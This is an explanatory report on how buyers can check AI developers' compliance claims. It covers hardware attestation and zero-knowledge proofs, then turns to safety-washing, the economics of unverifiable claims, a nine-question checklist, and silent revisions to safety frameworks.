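The record also doesn't show that customers are using the model that was tested. A developer could fix this by running the public version in sealed environments too, so that a customer's software could check the model's hash before sending a request. Every update to the model would then produce a new hash and require a new test. This would be inconvenient for a company that adjusts its models every few weeks, but customers could see exactly when an old result stopped applying. The hash also wouldn't cover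 filters and instructions outside the sealed environment, which can greatly affect the product's safety.

The system also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from the secure environments of current Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so the risk is small for a customer who rents computing power from a reputable company. It is greater if the developer owns the server and wants to cheat, since the developer could extract the key and sign a false result. Running the audit in a data centre that neither side controls could reduce this risk. At AAL-4, auditors would also take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering.

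Zero-knowledge proofs do not rely on the chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the answers came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof, and it is practically impossible to fake, even with full control of the hardware.

Zero-knowledge proofs require far more computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a test with 1,000 questions would take a little over ten days on the same equipment, and the leading models are probably much larger. In the basic version of the method, the developer also has to see the questions to run the model and make the proof. The method therefore protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, so it is poorly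 suited to tests about weapons, where the auditor wants to keep the questions confidential. For those tests, a secure chip in a neutral data centre is more practical for now.

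## How can a reader tell a substantiated claim from safety-washing?

Few model releases come with a signed audit, so readers usually have to judge a compliance claim by its wording and whatever the developer has published. A useful test is whether a noncompliant developer could have made the same claim just as easily.

### Where the term comes from

The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to criticise hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the planet, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. Scholl (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would present their projects as safer than they were. One of his examples was a start-up that wanted to train AI models to use every software interface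 in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl probably didn't invent the word, because a commenter on his post remembered hearing it often in AI ethics in 2018.

The research paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, to mean presenting an improvement in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. More capable models score better on many safety benchmarks, so a developer can truthfully report a higher safety score without having worked on safety.

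Research on greenwashing is older and covers more kinds of claim. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions from 332 articles and concluded that companies greenwash by giving false, vague, irrelevant or selective information. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, concentrate on selective information. They cite a campaign group's complaint that the cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. A developer does much the same if it advertises an audit of one product and lets buyers assume the audit covers the rest.

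### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| False | A developer says it meets the AI Act's transparency duties but has no training summary for a model the rules cover | The claim is wrong, whatever the developer believed |
| True but misleading | A developer announces its ISO 42001 certificate under the headline "Our safest model yet" | The certificate is real but doesn't support the headline |
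| Sincere, with weak evidence | Meta concluded from poorly run tests that its models were far from dangerous at hacking | The conclusion may be right, but the tests don't show it |
| Substantiated | The developers of Apertus say they have disclosed their main training datasets, and anyone can read the list | The reader can rely on this claim, but not on broader ones |

Not every bad compliance claim is safety-washing. A developer that falsely says it has published a training summary misleads people about its legal compliance, but perhaps not about how dangerous its model is. A correct conclusion drawn from weak tests, like Meta's, is not safety-washing either. But the same tests would have misled people badly if the model had been dangerous, so a buyer should discount weak evidence even from an honest developer.

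It is hard to show that a developer meant to mislead anyone. The engineers who ran a test seldom write the announcement, and a marketing team can drop a qualification without understanding why it was there. Outsiders would normally need internal messages to show what people knew, and they rarely see those without a subpoena or a whistleblower.

Patterns across many documents can suggest a motive. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with what the developers said about the changes. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, but only 52% of those that strengthened one. Carelessness alone should have produced similar rates. The gap suggests that concern for reputation affects what developers announce, but it can't show that anyone intended to hide a particular change. An AI system did the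 first round of coding, and only Zhu, who designed the study, checked it.

A reader seldom needs to determine whether a company intended to mislead. Only 11.1% of the definitions that Koch and Denner collected mention intent, and US consumer protection law doesn't require intent for a claim to be deceptive. A hospital that buys an unsafe model is no better off if the supplier was sincere. Intent matters more when a court sets a penalty or a buyer decides whether to trust the company again.

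### When a claim carries information

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it takes no effort or money to send and nobody can check it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Crawford and Sobel's classic result that a listener can learn less from such a message when the speaker's interests are further from their own. Nearly every developer wants buyers to believe that it complies, so buyers learn little from a claim that is easy to make and hard to check.

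An invented example shows how much checking matters. Suppose 60 of 100 developers comply with a rule, and all 60 say so. If nobody checks, 36 of the 40 that don't comply also claim to. If checks are likely, only 4 of them do.

| | Compliant developers making the claim | Other developers making the claim | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 60 | 36 | 60 ÷ 96 = 62.5% |
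| Checks are likely | 60 | 4 | 60 ÷ 64 ≈ 94% |

Before hearing a claim, a buyer puts the chance of compliance at 60%. The claim raises that estimate by only 2.5 percentage points without checks but by about 34 points with them, even if nobody has checked this developer, because checks deter most false claims. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers, so the example shows only why buyers should care who might check a claim.

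A developer that cared only about money would make a false claim whenever the expected gain exceeded the cost of getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose, again inventing the figures, that a false claim would win a contract worth $2 million in profit and the chance of detection is 10%. The cost of getting caught would have to exceed $20 million to make the lie unprofitable. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation would cost this developer an average of $100,000. If better checks raised the chance of detection to 50%, the cost of getting caught would only have to exceed $4 million.

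A developer caught making a false compliance claim can lose customers and face lawsuits as well as fines, so the deterrent may be stronger than the fine alone. Developers that wrongly believe they comply aren't deciding whether to risk a false claim, but a large penalty still gives them a reason to check.

### Nine questions to ask, in order

1. Which rule does the claim name, and which version of it? If it names no rule, the reader has nothing to compare it with.
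2. Does it cover the company, the model or the product?
3. Which version of the model does it cover, and on what date was it true?
4. Who checked? "A third party" is not an answer without a name.
5. What access did they have? Someone who read a policy knows less than someone who ran the model without its safeguards.
6. What did the check exclude?
7. Where is the evidence, and who may read it?
8. What happens to the developer if the claim is false?
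9. Does the law demand the same of every competitor anyway? If so, the claim may be true and still give no reason to prefer this developer.

The quickest questions come first, because there is little point in asking about an auditor's access if the developer can't say which rule and which model its claim refers to.

The table gives the usual answers for three common statements. A particular developer may have better ones.

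| Question | "EU AI Act compliant" | "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | "Released in accordance with our safety framework" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | Unclear until the developer names the articles it means | The 2023 standard | One of the developer's own documents, in the version that applied on the release date |
| Company, model or product | The model, for general-purpose AI duties; the product, for high-risk rules | The company's management system | Mostly the model |
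| Model version and date | Many models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply | No model version; the certificate normally lasts three years | The version tested may differ from the one released |
| Who checked | Usually only the developer | A certification body that the developer pays | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Access | Complete for the developer; the AI Office can demand it | Interviews and a sample of records | Often early versions of the model, but few internal records |
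| What was excluded | Duties that don't apply, such as most documentation for some open-source models | Activities outside the scope, and usually any test of the model | Risks that the framework doesn't cover, or that nobody tested |
| Where the evidence is | The training summary is public; most of the rest is confidential | In the certificate, the statement of applicability and the audit report | Partly in the system card, partly in internal records |
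| If it is false | Fines for breaking the Act; consumer law for misleading advertising | The certifier can withdraw the certificate; advertising law also applies | SB 53 penalties if the framework is the binding one; otherwise mainly the law on misleading statements |
| Required of competitors | Yes, for the most part | No | Large frontier developers must have a framework in California, but they choose what it requires |

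### "EU AI Act compliant"

A reader should look for the training summary first, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one and the search takes only minutes. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists 80 summaries that the group found and 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. The 46 include four of IBM's Granite 4 models, and IBM's ISO certificate can't make up for a missing summary. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sister models, Sol and Terra, although OpenAI says it publishes summaries in accordance with its obligations.

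These gaps are reasons to question the companies, but they don't prove a breach. AIAL calls its analysis preliminary and says finding the summaries was the hardest part. One summary might also cover several related models.

A published summary of training data supports a much narrower claim than "EU AI Act compliant". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template for these summaries is meant to make training data more transparent and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Even an excellent summary therefore gives readers very little information about whether a model is dangerous.

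The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5 names four versions of the model, gives 14 July 2026 as the date they went on the EU market, and describes the main datasets one by one. AIAL considers the Apertus team's summary a role model, partly because the team responded well to criticism. But the provider ticks "Yes" for using web crawlers and AI-generated data without describing either under those headings.

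The provider also answers "No" when asked whether it signed the EU Code of Practice, then refers readers to "our Code of Practice", in a file with "EU Code of Practice" in its name. Someone who saw only the file name could easily think the provider had signed. The provider can still comply with the Act by other means.

The summary also helps a reader estimate whether training reached 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. The provider reports 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns). The largest version has 70 billion parameters, so the text alone would have taken roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold, but images and audio add to the total, so a buyer could reasonably ask for the full calculation.

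To verify the broader claim, a buyer would also need the copyright policy. Unless the open-source exemption applies, they would need the technical documentation and the information for companies building on the model as well. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to have all of these ready. If the model poses systemic risk, the buyer would also need the risk assessment and security records, which the developer will probably show only to the AI Office. In that case, the developer can list each duty that applies and say where the evidence is, which is more useful than just calling the model "compliant".

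### "ISO/IEC 42001 certified"

The certificate and its statement of applicability are almost enough to verify a claim of certification, if the certifier or a public register confirms that the certificate is still valid. If the developer won't show a customer the certificate's scope, the customer should assume that the certificate may not cover the model they want to buy.

For a claim about the model's safety, the buyer needs a test report instead, naming the model version, the methods and the results.

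Certification may give buyers more reason to be suspicious when a developer says it has no test results to show. In Lyon and Maxwell's economic model, a good environmental management system discourages companies with poor expected performance from greenwashing, because a company that measures its pollution properly can't easily pass off its silence as ignorance. Similarly, a developer with a certified AI management system should have records of its test results. This is an inference from a theoretical model of pollution, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI developers.

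### "Released in accordance with our safety framework"

To check this statement, a reader needs the exact text that applied on the day of the release, and developers often make it hard to find. Zhu found that when developers described their revisions, they did not fully identify 64% of material changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with different text but kept the same web address or version label.

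Even a list of changes may not let a reader verify how a framework has changed. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which binds it under SB 53, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic describes the changes but has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, so a reader can't check the descriptions. But it has published every revision of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2 with the changes marked. It helps to save a dated copy of any framework you rely on, so that you can compare it with later versions.

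Comparing the developer's internal release record with the version of the framework that applied to the release would settle the claim. The record should show each test the framework required, the result, any exception, and who approved the release. A developer could publish most of this as a table in the system card, with sensitive results removed.

Even that might not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the Preparedness Framework required. If OpenAI had written in an internal memo before the release that the extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the memo would have been good evidence that it hadn't invented this reading to excuse the release. Critics could still have argued that the reading was wrong.

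### What the checklist gets wrong

A developer with a large compliance department can answer all nine questions neatly and still have a dangerous model, while a small team that tested carefully may have little documentation. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) therefore uses two separate ratings. The reader scores the document in eight weighted categories, with the most weight on safeguards and the risk that remains after them, and then rates confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. A well-organised system card that depends on secret tests could score highly but deserve low confidence.

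Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence secret, as with tests about biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues also point out that many confidential details need an expert to interpret them. Samadi gives partial credit when a developer explains what it withheld and why, but little or none when it doesn't report something. This seems fair because a developer can nearly always say that it ran a test and who reviewed the result, even if it can't publish the questions.

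Too much scepticism can also do harm. If buyers dismiss every claim, a developer gains nothing by paying for a proper audit. Koch and Denner cite research suggesting that distrust of green claims can reduce sales of products that really are sustainable. They also describe "greenhushing", in which companies make themselves look less green than they are.

Lyon and Maxwell found something similar in their model, in which an activist audits companies that report only good news and punishes those that hid bad news. More pressure reduced greenwashing, but it also led some of the better companies to disclose nothing. In the invented example, suppose fear of criticism silenced half of the 60 compliant developers. About 88% of claims (30 out of 34) would still be true, but a buyer who avoided all 66 silent developers would reject 30 that complied.

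Readers can reduce this problem by not punishing developers for candour. Critics can find far more to object to in Anthropic's long system cards than in a two-page model card, so a buyer who counts objections will favour the developer that disclosed less.

A missing document is more suspicious when it would be easy to provide. Lyon and Maxwell cite earlier work showing that if companies can prove good news at no cost, buyers can get them to disclose everything by assuming the worst about whatever they leave out. This works less well when proof is expensive, or when buyers can't tell whether the company has the information. A developer can easily publish a certificate's scope or a framework's date, so buyers should be suspicious if it refuses. They should be more forgiving if it withholds the details of a weapons test, and ask instead for the name of an outsider who has read them.
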